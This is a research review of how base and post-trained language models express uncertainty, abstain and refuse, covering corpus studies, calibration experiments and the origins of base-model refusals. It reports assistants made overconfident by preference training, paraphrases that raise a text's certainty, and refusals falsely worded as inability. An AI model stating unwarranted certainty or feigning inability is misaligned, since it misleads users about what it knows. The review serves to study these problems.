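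*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest newer study of corpora. The researchers counted how often more than 200 markers appeared in samples of news articles, scientific preprints, Reddit comments and old books, and found that the mix differs a lot by type of text. They then asked six commercial chat models exam questions and compared how often each marker appeared in the replies and in the corpora. The frequency rankings agreed moderately, with a Kendall correlation of 0.33 to 0.53 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). For percentages, the correlation was 0.06 to 0.47. The researchers couldn't confirm that the models had trained on these texts. Any fluent writer of English would also show some agreement with the corpora, because "might" is more common than "ostensibly". Post-training may also have changed how the chat models hedge.

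### How to count phrases, and what goes wrong

The tool infini-gram can easily count an exact phrase, such as "I'm not sure", in a very large corpus. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of the phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program only needs to find the first and the last to count them.

Deciding which phrases to look for is much harder. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) combined two existing lists into 536 "hedging terms". Three reviewers judged that only 386 of them make a statement less certain. They labelled 104 as neutral, including "conclusion" and "atypical", and 46 as making a statement more certain, including "definitely". Researchers also disagree about common phrases. Zhou and colleagues class "I believe" as a hedge, while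 Ulmer and colleagues class it as a certainty marker, along with "likely" and "should".

Simple matching rules cause other errors. Ulmer and colleagues convert all text to lower case and include "may" in their list, so a birthday on 8 May would count as a hedge. They do subtract negated forms and longer markers that contain shorter ones, as "impossible" contains "possible". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) ignores any marker that appears within three tokens after a word like "not" or "never". This rule catches "not clearly" but misses "I don't think that this is clearly wrong". Deleting negated markers can also remove the expressions a researcher wants to study. In the sample of 100 uses of "100%", it would discard all 22 that expressed uncertainty.

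Even a correctly identified hedge may not express doubt. Ulmer and colleagues review linguistic research showing that people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Sincere hedges are also vague. People use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Hedging customs also differ between languages and fields. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) cites a study of applied linguistics articles that found more hedging in German than in Chinese. A corpus could therefore become more hedged just because its developers added more German papers.

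Counts of admitted ignorance miss people who didn't know the answer and stayed silent. They miss even more on Stack Exchange, where moderators delete replies that don't try to answer the question. An unanswered question is a sign that users didn't know, but the page contains no "I don't know" for a model to learn from. A low count of the phrase may reflect a website's rules more than its users' knowledge.

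### What filters and rewriting may do to hedges

Developers discard most of the raw web before training, and many use a program to score each page for quality. This filtering could considerably change the share of hedged text. There seems to be no published count of hedges or admissions of ignorance in FineWeb or Dolma, two large open corpora, before or after filtering, so for now one can only infer the effect from how the filters work.

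The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small classifier trained to predict a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is, from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much such ratings depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructed to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores of two similar filters rose by slightly more. If the passing score were 3, each filter would have rejected the original but accepted the rewrite for 5 to 7% of the pages. Wikipedia articles don't use phrases like "I think" or "not sure, sorry", so a filter with this bias probably removes some conversational hedging. The experiment doesn't show how much, because the rewriting changed many features of the text at once.

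Some filters, however, favor kinds of page where hedges are common. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 kinds of page and compares the mix before and after filtering. The FineWeb-Edu filter increased the share of encyclopedic articles and tutorials, but also of academic writing and question-and-answer forums, where hedges are common. A filter from *DataComp-LM* (2024) did the same and kept far more comment sections than FineWeb-Edu. It is a classifier trained to distinguish reference texts, mostly conversations with GPT-4, from ordinary web pages.

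Filtering could raise or lower the overall rate of hedging. Suppose forum posts make up 10% of a corpus and contain 400 hedges per million words, while the other pages contain 100. The overall rate is 130. A filter that doubles the share of forum posts raises it to 160. But if the filter also selects the posts that sound most like an encyclopedia, and those contain only 200 hedges per million words, the overall rate falls to 120. Measuring a filter's effect therefore requires counting hedges in the pages it keeps and discards, not just in each type of page. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which examined how 16 corpus filters treat African American Language, could serve as a model for such a study.

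Some developers have language models rephrase web pages for use as training data, which can remove hedges more directly. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how expressed certainty changes when a model rewrites a text. They gave five assistants 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports, and asked for paraphrases, news-style versions or simplified versions. In one case, the original listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause.

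On average, 30 to 49% of a model's outputs changed the level of certainty, depending on the model. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Style made a large difference. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote scientific findings as news, the share with changed certainty rose from 48 to 75%. On radiology reports, the same model raised certainty in 20% of examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it. Another model judged which version sounded more certain. It agreed with the average human judgement better than a typical annotator did, but people agreed only weakly with each other. The percentages are therefore rough, though the tendency towards more certainty is fairly clear. The same tendency should appear in rewritten training data if developers use similar models and prompts, but no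 one has measured this in a pretraining corpus.

Rewriting may also change which hedges survive. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that when a model summarised transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, the summaries lost many conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more common. If the same happens in English, a rewritten corpus would have fewer phrases like "I'm not sure, but maybe" and relatively more like "it may be the case that". A base model trained on it would have fewer examples of people describing their own uncertainty.

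### Tracing stated confidence to training documents

Instead of counting phrases across a whole corpus, researchers can start from a model's output and look for the documents behind it. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, did this for models that state their confidence as a number. Most of the models belong to the OLMo family, whose developers publish the training data. The method has four steps:

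1. The model answers a trivia question and then gives the probability that its answer is correct.
2. A search of the training data finds ten documents that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for a probability and the number given.
3. For each document, the researchers calculate how training on it would change the model's numbers for input words. They compare this with the change from training on the model's own exchange. The more similar the two changes, the greater the document's estimated influence.
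4. They compare every document on the topic with every document about confidence, and divide the number of comparisons won by the topic documents by the number they lost.

A ratio above 1 means documents about the topic had more influence. For pretraining documents, the ratio was 0.75 for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 1.12 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Xia and colleagues infer that the larger model may copy how people talk about confidence without learning when confidence is justified. For instance, documents containing the word "confidence" may affect its answer even when they are unrelated to the question.

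This is weak evidence for the copying problem that theory predicts. A ratio of 0.75 means that topic documents won 43% of the comparisons, and 1.12 means that they won 53%. The ratios also barely changed when the researchers left the stated confidence out of the calculation (0.74 instead of 0.75 for the larger model). They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the method measures influence on the exchange as a whole and hardly captures the confidence. The researchers acknowledge that such influence estimates sometimes predict retraining results badly, and that a search for shared words misses relevant documents with different wording.

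The models were all instruction-tuned, so the results don't directly describe base models. A model's ratio generally stayed on the same side of 1 across different stages of post-training. Xia and colleagues suggest that pretraining may determine which side, but they did not test the base models.

### Checking "I don't know" against the corpus

An open corpus also lets researchers check whether a model could have learned an answer. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, did this for Pythia, a family of base models trained on the Pile. They took questions from TriviaQA and searched a deduplicated version of the Pile for documents that contained both the answer and the key names in the question. They then used a language model to check whether any of up to 100 of these documents per question gave the answer. If none did, they searched again for passages with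 a similar meaning. They labeled a question unanswerable only if both searches failed. The resulting test has 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones. The language model's judgments agreed with those of human annotators 83% of the time, so some labels are wrong.

Earlier work often treated a question as unknown to a model if the model didn't answer it correctly every time. Kusuma and colleagues report that the corpus contained an answer to 94.7% of such questions, and conclude that the earlier method confuses inconsistency with ignorance. But a model doesn't necessarily know everything in its corpus. If a fact appeared once in billions of words and Pythia cannot recall it, "I don't know" would be an honest reply, yet a test based on whether the corpus contains an answer would count that reply as an error.

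The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, a base model, was prompted to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but it almost never did. The published precision and recall imply that it abstained on only about 220 of the 11,266 questions, or 2%. Even if all of those were unanswerable, it still tried to answer more than 60% of the unanswerable questions. The instruction was therefore not enough to make the model admit ignorance. The result doesn't show whether more admissions of ignorance in its training data, the Pile, would have helped.

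Kusuma and colleagues improved the results by adding retrieval from the corpus. For each question, the system retrieves the ten most similar passages from the Pile, and a fine-tuned copy of Pythia checks whether any of them contains the answer. If none does, the system outputs "I don't know". Otherwise, a second fine-tuned copy answers using the first passage that does. The main score, which combines precision and recall, was 59, compared with 31 for the prompted model and 40 for the best fine-tuned model without retrieval. The system abstained about 1,950 times. Since only 594 questions were unanswerable, at least 1,350 of these abstentions were on questions that the corpus could answer. The gain comes from retrieval, and the base model itself is no better at identifying questions it can't answer.

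Pythia gave its answers nearly the same probabilities on answerable and unanswerable questions. This comparison can't show that its confidence is useless, because Pythia answered only 31% of the answerable questions correctly. It couldn't recall the answer to most questions in either group, so even a well-calibrated model would have low confidence on many questions in both.

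## How well base models know what they know

Pythia gives similar probabilities on answerable and unanswerable questions, but this doesn't show whether it is calibrated. Researchers have measured calibration in many other base models, and most are well calibrated when they answer directly, even though nobody trained them to be. But their wording conveys little of this calibration.

### Early results on multiple-choice questions

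*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The biggest models were well calibrated on the multiple-choice questions of BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included solved examples. Calibration held even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

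Replacing the last answer option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration. The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples didn't help. Choosing "none of the above" makes a definite claim about the other options, so it isn't the same as abstaining. But it does require a model to judge whether any answer is good enough, which is harder than judging which one is best.

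Kadavath and colleagues also showed the models their own answers to open questions and had them label each answer "True" or "False". Without examples, the probability the models gave to "True" usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The target for each trivia question was the percentage of 30 sampled answers that were right. On new trivia questions the predictions were well calibrated, and a question the model usually got right received a higher score than one it usually got wrong 86% of the time, where chance is 50%. On a different task, predicting words in stories, this fell to 61%, and the scores were far too low. Two models of similar ability but with different pretraining data were each somewhat better at predicting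 their own success than the other's, so the predictions reflect the particular model and not only how hard a question is for everyone.

The team briefly tested an assistant built from the same base models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards replies that people rate highly. Its calibration looked very poor, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. This adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to total 1, which keeps the options in the same order. If the assistant gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, the adjusted values are about 68% and 11%. The assistant's original probabilities still held useful information about its accuracy, but they were overconfident.

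OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it less so.

### Grouping fifty answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models on open questions, which require the model to produce an answer, unlike multiple-choice questions, which include the right answer in the prompt. Each prompt contained five solved examples followed by the test question. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For factual questions, a second language model shortened each answer to its essential content and judged which of the shortened answers meant the same thing. Simple text matching was enough for most of the mathematics answers.

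An invented set of 50 answers to the question of who discovered tabun might look like this:

| Sampled answer | Times | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun. | 14 | Schrader |
| The German chemist Gerhard Schrader did. | 11 | Schrader |
| I think it was Schrader. | 6 | Schrader |
| Fritz Haber discovered it. | 12 | Haber |
| The discoverer was Otto Ambros. | 5 | Ambros |
| I don't know who discovered tabun. | 2 | No answer |

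The largest group has 31 of the 50 answers, so the model's confidence is 62%. Counting exact wordings would understate this confidence, because the most common sentence makes up only 28% of the answers. The model's answer counts as "Schrader", which is correct. One question isn't enough to tell whether 62% was the right level of confidence, so Nakkiran and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset.

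The grouping ignores the hedge in "I think it was Schrader". If "I don't know" were the largest group, the model would be marked wrong because the reply doesn't match the reference answer. An honest model that always abstained when it lacked an answer would therefore look badly miscalibrated. However, "I don't know" is probably rarely the largest group, since the five examples in the prompt all give answers.

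### Why a model must foresee its own answer

The next-token loss penalises miscalibration that a simple adjustment could remove. Nakkiran and colleagues ask which adjustments a model can learn. If the answers a model gives most often are right less often than its confidence implies, training should make every wording of them a little less likely. But the model writes one token at a time, and if its answer is Gerhard Schrader, the first token might be "Gerhard", "The" or "It". To adjust that token's probability correctly, the model must already have an estimate of how often it will end up naming Schrader, though it doesn't need information about whether Schrader is the right answer.

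The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, and for this they have only partial theoretical support. The theory leads to three predictions:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, because they can usually foresee what they will say.
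- Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, because a model often can't foresee the result of a long calculation.
- Reinforcement learning and preference training can break it too, because they optimise something other than the next-token loss. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same loss as pretraining, so it need not do so.

This argument can hold even if the corpus contains no hedges, but only if the test questions resemble text the model learned from and their answers agree with that text. Poor calibration on TruthfulQA would not surprise Nakkiran and colleagues, because the web repeats many of the misconceptions the benchmark tests. The good TruthfulQA result from 2022 doesn't contradict this, because those models could see the correct answer among the options.

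### Results for base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used trivia questions, difficult factual questions, school word problems and harder, mostly competition-level mathematics. Depending on the prompt, the models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning (mathematics only).

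Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. This included models with fewer than a billion parameters. They answer fewer questions correctly, but their samples also agree less often, so their measured confidence is lower too. In the 2022 multiple-choice results, calibration did depend on model size, possibly because small models have trouble connecting an answer to its letter, which open questions don't require.

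Step-by-step reasoning made the same base models underconfident in mathematics. On a school problem, for example, 30 of 50 solutions might reach the correct number while the other 20 reach many different wrong ones. The confidence is 60%, but the most common answer to such problems is almost always right. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

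To check the explanation, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. The models were well calibrated where this was easy to learn. Calibration was poor where it was hard to learn, which was the case for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This is only a correlation over 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on school mathematics, but it fits the theory's most distinctive prediction.

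### What post-training does to the probabilities

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The most informative comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on demonstrations were fairly well calibrated. The third version had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones, and it was clearly miscalibrated. As the theory would suggest, the miscalibration in this case came from preference training rather than from learning to follow instructions.

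Further training can restore calibration lost during alignment. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.195 after DPO. A temperature adjustment reduced it to 0.113, and fine-tuning designed to improve calibration reduced it to 0.024. Training only for low calibration error brought the error close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

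Post-training can also change where in a response a model's confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) further trained one instruction-tuned Qwen model on mathematics in three ways. They measured confidence before the model had written anything, by how strongly its probabilities favoured a few opening tokens. They then paired problems the model solved with problems it failed, from a set of 500. The original model was more confident on the solved problem in 61% of pairs. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 26%, so before it began to reason, the model was usually more confident on the problems it would fail.

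The same model's confidence became useful after reasoning. When Li and colleagues kept only the 10% of its solutions with the highest confidence and took the most common answer among them, its average accuracy over four tests rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same method made the other two trained models less accurate. These results concern how confidence ranks problems and solutions, not calibration, and the study included no base model. Certainty about the first word of a solution is also a crude measure of certainty about the answer. Even so, the results are a reason not to describe a post-trained model as simply well or badly calibrated.

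### What models put into words

Users normally see one answer and no probabilities, so they have to judge its certainty from the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied that wording in nine assistants, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and the LLaMA-2 chat models. They asked 284 multiple-choice exam questions, using 49 prompts. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers contained a hedge, a certainty marker or similar wording, compared with 65% when the prompt asked for an indication of certainty.

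Across all prompts except the plain one, 20% of answers contained certainty markers and 14% contained hedges. Answers with certainty markers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording was therefore some indication of accuracy, but nearly half of the answers with certainty markers were wrong.

Most readers treat a plain statement, one without markers of certainty or uncertainty, as a confident one. In one study, 25 people read the openings of answers to difficult questions about capital cities and chose whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings with certainty markers. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

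Zhou and colleagues then gave the same prompts to versions of some of these models from earlier in training. The GPT-3 base model and a version fine-tuned on instructions used more hedges than certainty markers. The version trained with RLHF used more certainty markers. The LLaMA-2 base and chat models differed in the same way, though the chat models had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF.

Next they tested an open reward model, a program that scores replies during RLHF, on questions about capitals with replies that differed only in their confidence wording. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with certainty markers 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. In the comparison data used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Certainty markers were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters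 tended to reject hedged texts, but they did not favour confident wording.

Zhou and colleagues trace the assistants' overconfidence to this bias. The difference in the preference data is small, though, and raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse in other ways. The reward model's scores are stronger evidence of a penalty on hedging itself, because the texts it scored differed only in how they worded confidence. But this reward model came from the OpenAssistant project, whereas OpenAI and Meta used their own to train the assistants in the study. Zhou and colleagues did not train a model on preference data without the bias, so it is uncertain how much of the change from base model to assistant is due to the bias.

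### Abstention before and after post-training

Post-training doesn't suppress every expression of uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer or contain a false assumption. Others omit essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog when the dose is in milligrams per kilogram. Abstention recall is the share of these questions on which a model abstains.

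Part of the study follows two Llama 3.1 base models through Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. The numbers are averages over the datasets, and accuracy refers to questions that do have an answer:

| Stage | Recall, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% | 42% | 50% |
| After fine-tuning on demonstrations | 43% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
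| After DPO | 53% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning with a checker | 51% | 66% | 75% | 79% |

DPO increased abstention by about 10 percentage points at both model sizes. The same kind of training damaged calibration in the Mistral comparison, so a model can abstain more often while its probabilities become less reliable. The last training stage reduced abstention slightly, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that its clear-cut reward for correct answers discourages doubt.

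Recall rose for most kinds of question but fell for those whose context left out necessary information, dropping sharply during fine-tuning on demonstrations. Twelve of the 20 datasets contain such questions, which probably explains why the smaller model's average didn't improve at that stage. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data included too few of these questions.

The gains partly reflect practice, because the Tülu 3 training data include the training portion of one of the benchmark's datasets. The base models' recall of 44% and 49% is surprisingly high, given that Pythia almost never abstained even when the prompt told it to. One reason is that *AbstentionBench* also counts a response as abstention if it asks for clarification, presents several viewpoints or corrects a false assumption. The language model that judged the responses may also have wrongly counted some of the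 base models' rambling as abstention. It was shown whether each question called for abstention, and the researchers checked its judgements only on assistants' responses.

Most of these questions also have something wrong with them, so they hardly test whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

### Calibration without honest wording

Base models learn calibrated probabilities without anyone adding hedges to the corpus for that purpose. The theory doesn't require such hedges, and the result held across four model families. Adding more hedges is therefore unlikely to improve semantic calibration, which was already good in nearly every base model that answered directly.

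This doesn't make a base model's wording honest. In the tabun example, 42 of the 50 replies name a chemist without hedging, and 17 of those name the wrong one. The model's uncertainty appears only when someone samples several answers to the same question. Base models seem to hedge more than assistants, but Zhou and colleagues didn't report whether the base models' hedges fell on their less reliable answers. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3 needed about 50 examples to place hedges itself, and even then the hedges were only a weak sign of error.

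The fine-tuned predictor from 2022 suggests that a model can learn to state its confidence based on what it knows. But its training targets came from sampling the model's own answers and checking how many were right. Ordinary web text has no such targets, because its hedges reflect what the writers knew rather than what the model knows.

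## Why base models refuse requests

Pythia almost never produced "I don't know" in response to trivia questions, even when the prompt instructed it to. Base models refuse harmful requests far more often, although they were not trained as assistants. Some of these refusals are worded as ignorance or inability, so their origin matters for honesty as well as safety.

### Three base models and 100 harmful requests

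Base models refuse many harmful requests, although many researchers assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and their chat versions refused 90%. Both the base and chat models refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't just refusing everything.

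A base model needs some sign that a reply should follow, so the researchers put each request into a chat format. For Qwen, they used the format of its chat version, including the special markers, which caused no problems. Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense in its chat format, so they changed the markers slightly. For LLaMA, they used the plain labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:". All three formats suggest a conversation with an assistant, and a base model that refuses is predicting what such an assistant would say. Small changes to a prompt can shift refusal rates a lot, and the researchers advise against relying on the exact figures.

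To score the replies, a program checked whether each one began with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". This is cheap, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose the request is for an email that tricks bank customers into revealing their passwords. The replies below are invented:

| Reply | Counts as a refusal | What it really is |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | Yes | A refusal |
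| I cannot write emails. | Yes | A claim of inability |
| I'm sorry for the delay. The email is below. | Yes | Compliance |
| That would be fraud. Find an honest job. | No | A refusal |
| Write an email. Write an email. Write an email. | No | Neither |

Kissane and colleagues expected the program to miss some refusals, especially from base models, and also read replies themselves as a check. Phrase lists probably work worse on newer text. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them had identical wording. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons. A base model trained on their transcripts might refuse in ways that an older list doesn't cover. The score also doesn't distinguish "I won't" from "I don't know how", which is a more serious weakness for questions about honesty.

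### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and people soon began posting its replies online. All the web pages in LLaMA 1's training data predate the release, yet the model refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and many were what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", a reply to the effect that the model doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. LLaMA 1's chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations instead. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, both newer than ChatGPT, often sounded like chatbots even as base models.

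The three models compared differ in size, data and developer. LLaMA 1 was also less capable in general and sometimes only repeated the instruction, so its claims of inability may result more from this weakness than from the date of its corpus.

A co-author later reported testing Pythia 12B, whose corpus, the Pile, is also older than ChatGPT. With only the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them with an introduction that described a chat between a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant but didn't mention refusing. Several of these refusals were worded as an inability to help. The co-author gave no refusal rate for harmless requests with this introduction, so it's unclear whether Pythia was responding to the harm or would have refused almost any request.

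Base and chat models appear to share an internal representation of refusal, though the match was weaker for LLaMA 1. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found little similarity between how the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B represent refusal.

### Refusal rates in newer base models

Later measurements confirm that base models refuse, but the rates vary widely:

| Base model | Web text newer than ChatGPT | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
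|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | No | About half | Not given separately |
| Pythia 12B, plain prompt | No | 13% | Not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 21% | 1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Yes | 56% | 5.5% |

The Llama 3.1 figures come from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, which used phrase matching on 100 requests of each kind. After post-training, the model refused 98% of the harmful requests.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested Olmo 3 on 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests, with eight replies to each. They used a classifier to label each full reply as a refusal or not, which avoids some of the problems of phrase matching. Many of the safe requests resemble unsafe ones. Olmo 3 never refused in its eight replies to a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), so it was not just reacting to alarming words. The classifier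 separately labeled 27% of the replies to unsafe requests as harmful, and about a sixth of the replies to those requests were neither refusals nor harmful.

However, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that the base version of a recent OLMo model rarely refused, while all its post-trained versions refused nearly every harmful prompt.

Llama 3.1 came after the release of ChatGPT but refused less often than LLaMA 1. This comparison is rough because the studies used different requests, prompts and scoring methods, but it counts against any explanation that relies on the date of the corpus alone.

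### Ordinary human text

People often decline requests, especially harmful ones. One commenter on the 2024 results guessed that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common on the internet. A model trained on many of them would sometimes continue a request with a refusal, often one that cites inability.

This is the only one of the four explanations considered here that easily accounts for LLaMA 1 and Pythia. It also fits the finding in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that even a base model usually doesn't comply if its reply already begins as a refusal. The paper attributes this to a natural pattern in language, which a model should learn in pretraining.

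*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) offers indirect support. An and colleagues fine-tuned base models on replies alone, without the requests. Some replies were refusals that explained which safety rule applied. The resulting models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on requests and replies together, so the base models could already match a refusal to the kind of request it belongs to. An and colleagues suggest that models learn how replies relate to requests from question-and-answer threads, such as those on Stack Exchange. However, the refusals used in training revealed much about the missing requests by stating the rule, and all four base models were newer than ChatGPT.

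There seems to be no published count of such refusals in a web corpus, which is the main gap in the evidence. Another commenter looked in the Pile for a refusal like Pythia's and found none, but a model can combine patterns from different pages into a sentence that no one has written. Writing about older technology might also have contributed, since before 2022 people wrote a lot about voice assistants and customer-service bots that failed to understand them. If Pythia learned what an "AI assistant" is from such pages, we would expect it to say it can't do things, but nobody has tested this.

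### Chatbot transcripts on the web

Recent web pages used to train models contain many replies by ChatGPT and its competitors, including refusals. Hugging Face, the company that built the FineWeb corpus, tried in 2024 to estimate how much of this text the corpus's web crawls contained. There is no reliable way to detect machine-written text, so it counted seven expressions that ChatGPT uses often, among them "as a large language model", "delve" and "certainly!". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply.

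This is good evidence that text in ChatGPT's style has spread, but much weaker evidence about refusals. Of the seven expressions, only "as a large language model" is obviously connected with refusals, and it also appears in news articles about chatbots. The published result combines all seven, so most of the rise could come from "delve" and "dive into".

A developer can train a base model on chatbot replies without meaning to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and didn't deliberately add synthetic text, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

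The wording of some refusals also suggests that base models learned them from chatbot text. When Wang and colleagues asked the Olmo 3 base model how to commit a massacre, one reply began "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that," which is almost word for word GPT-4o's standard refusal. People rarely turn each other down in these words. The model could have learned them from chatbot transcripts on the web or from synthetic data that the developers added.

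Other evidence suggests that base models don't pick up every chatbot habit. The phrase "testament to" is about 30 times as frequent in the machine-written texts of *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) as in a comparable collection of human English. Nearly all of those uses come from instruction-tuned models, and the phrase is rare or absent in text by base models. This weakens the leakage explanation only a little, because the machine-written texts imitate published prose, which rarely sounds like a chatbot. A good text predictor is more likely to produce chatbot language when the prompt contains the label "Assistant:".

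### Instruction data in the training mix

Some developers deliberately include requests and model replies in the corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes adding data from Tülu 3, the post-training recipe that *AbstentionBench* examined stage by stage, during midtraining to prepare the model for later instruction tuning. Because these data include some examples of abstaining, the Olmo 3 base model may have learned something about abstaining as well as following instructions.

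In one trial, the developers kept the special markers that separate turns in the chat data. The model then produced these markers in its answers to test questions, and its score on school word problems fell from 49% to 0%, mostly because the grading program could no longer read the answers. The developers removed the markers from the final data. If a few billion tokens at the end of training can change the format of a model's answers this much, they could plausibly also teach it a stock refusal.

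The evidence for Qwen is less direct. According to *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), Qwen2.5's pretraining corpus mixed web text with question-and-answer pairs written by instruction-tuned Qwen2 models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that all the Qwen2.5 base models it tested answered questions like chat models, even without a chat format. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) take refusals by pretrained Qwen models as a sign that these models had already gone through some alignment. But the 2024 experiment used the older Qwen 1.5, whose corpus contents are not public. That corpus plausibly included instruction data too, given how well the model handled the special markers of its chat format.

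Instruction data in the training mix can't explain refusals by LLaMA 1 or Pythia. For newer models, this explanation is at least as plausible as web transcripts, because instruction data are concentrated and come late in training. Some developers also add refusals to pretraining deliberately, as in *Safety Pretraining* (2025).

### Safety filtering

Removing harmful pages from pretraining data could raise a base model's refusal rate even if no refusals are added. Suppose 100 pages in a corpus contain a harmful request, and the reply complies on 80 of them and refuses on 20. If a filter removes only 60 of the complying pages, 20 complying and 20 refusing pages are left. Refusals now make up 50% of the replies instead of 20%, so a good text predictor will refuse about half the time.

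Whether filtering harmful content changes the share of refusals depends on what the filter detects. A filter that detects the topic would also remove refusals, because the harmful request is on the same page. If there are 80 complying pages and 20 refusals, and the filter discards three quarters of each, 20 complying pages and 5 refusals remain, so the share of refusals is still 20%.

Google's technical report on Gemma 2 says that the pretraining data was filtered to make harmful output less likely from both the base model and the chat model. One commenter on the 2024 results proposed this filtering as the main reason for Gemma's refusals. They later withdrew the comment because LLaMA 1 refused too, but still thought filtering might help explain why newer models refuse more fluently. Filtering is the least well supported of the four explanations, since no one has compared Gemma's refusal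 rates with and without it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

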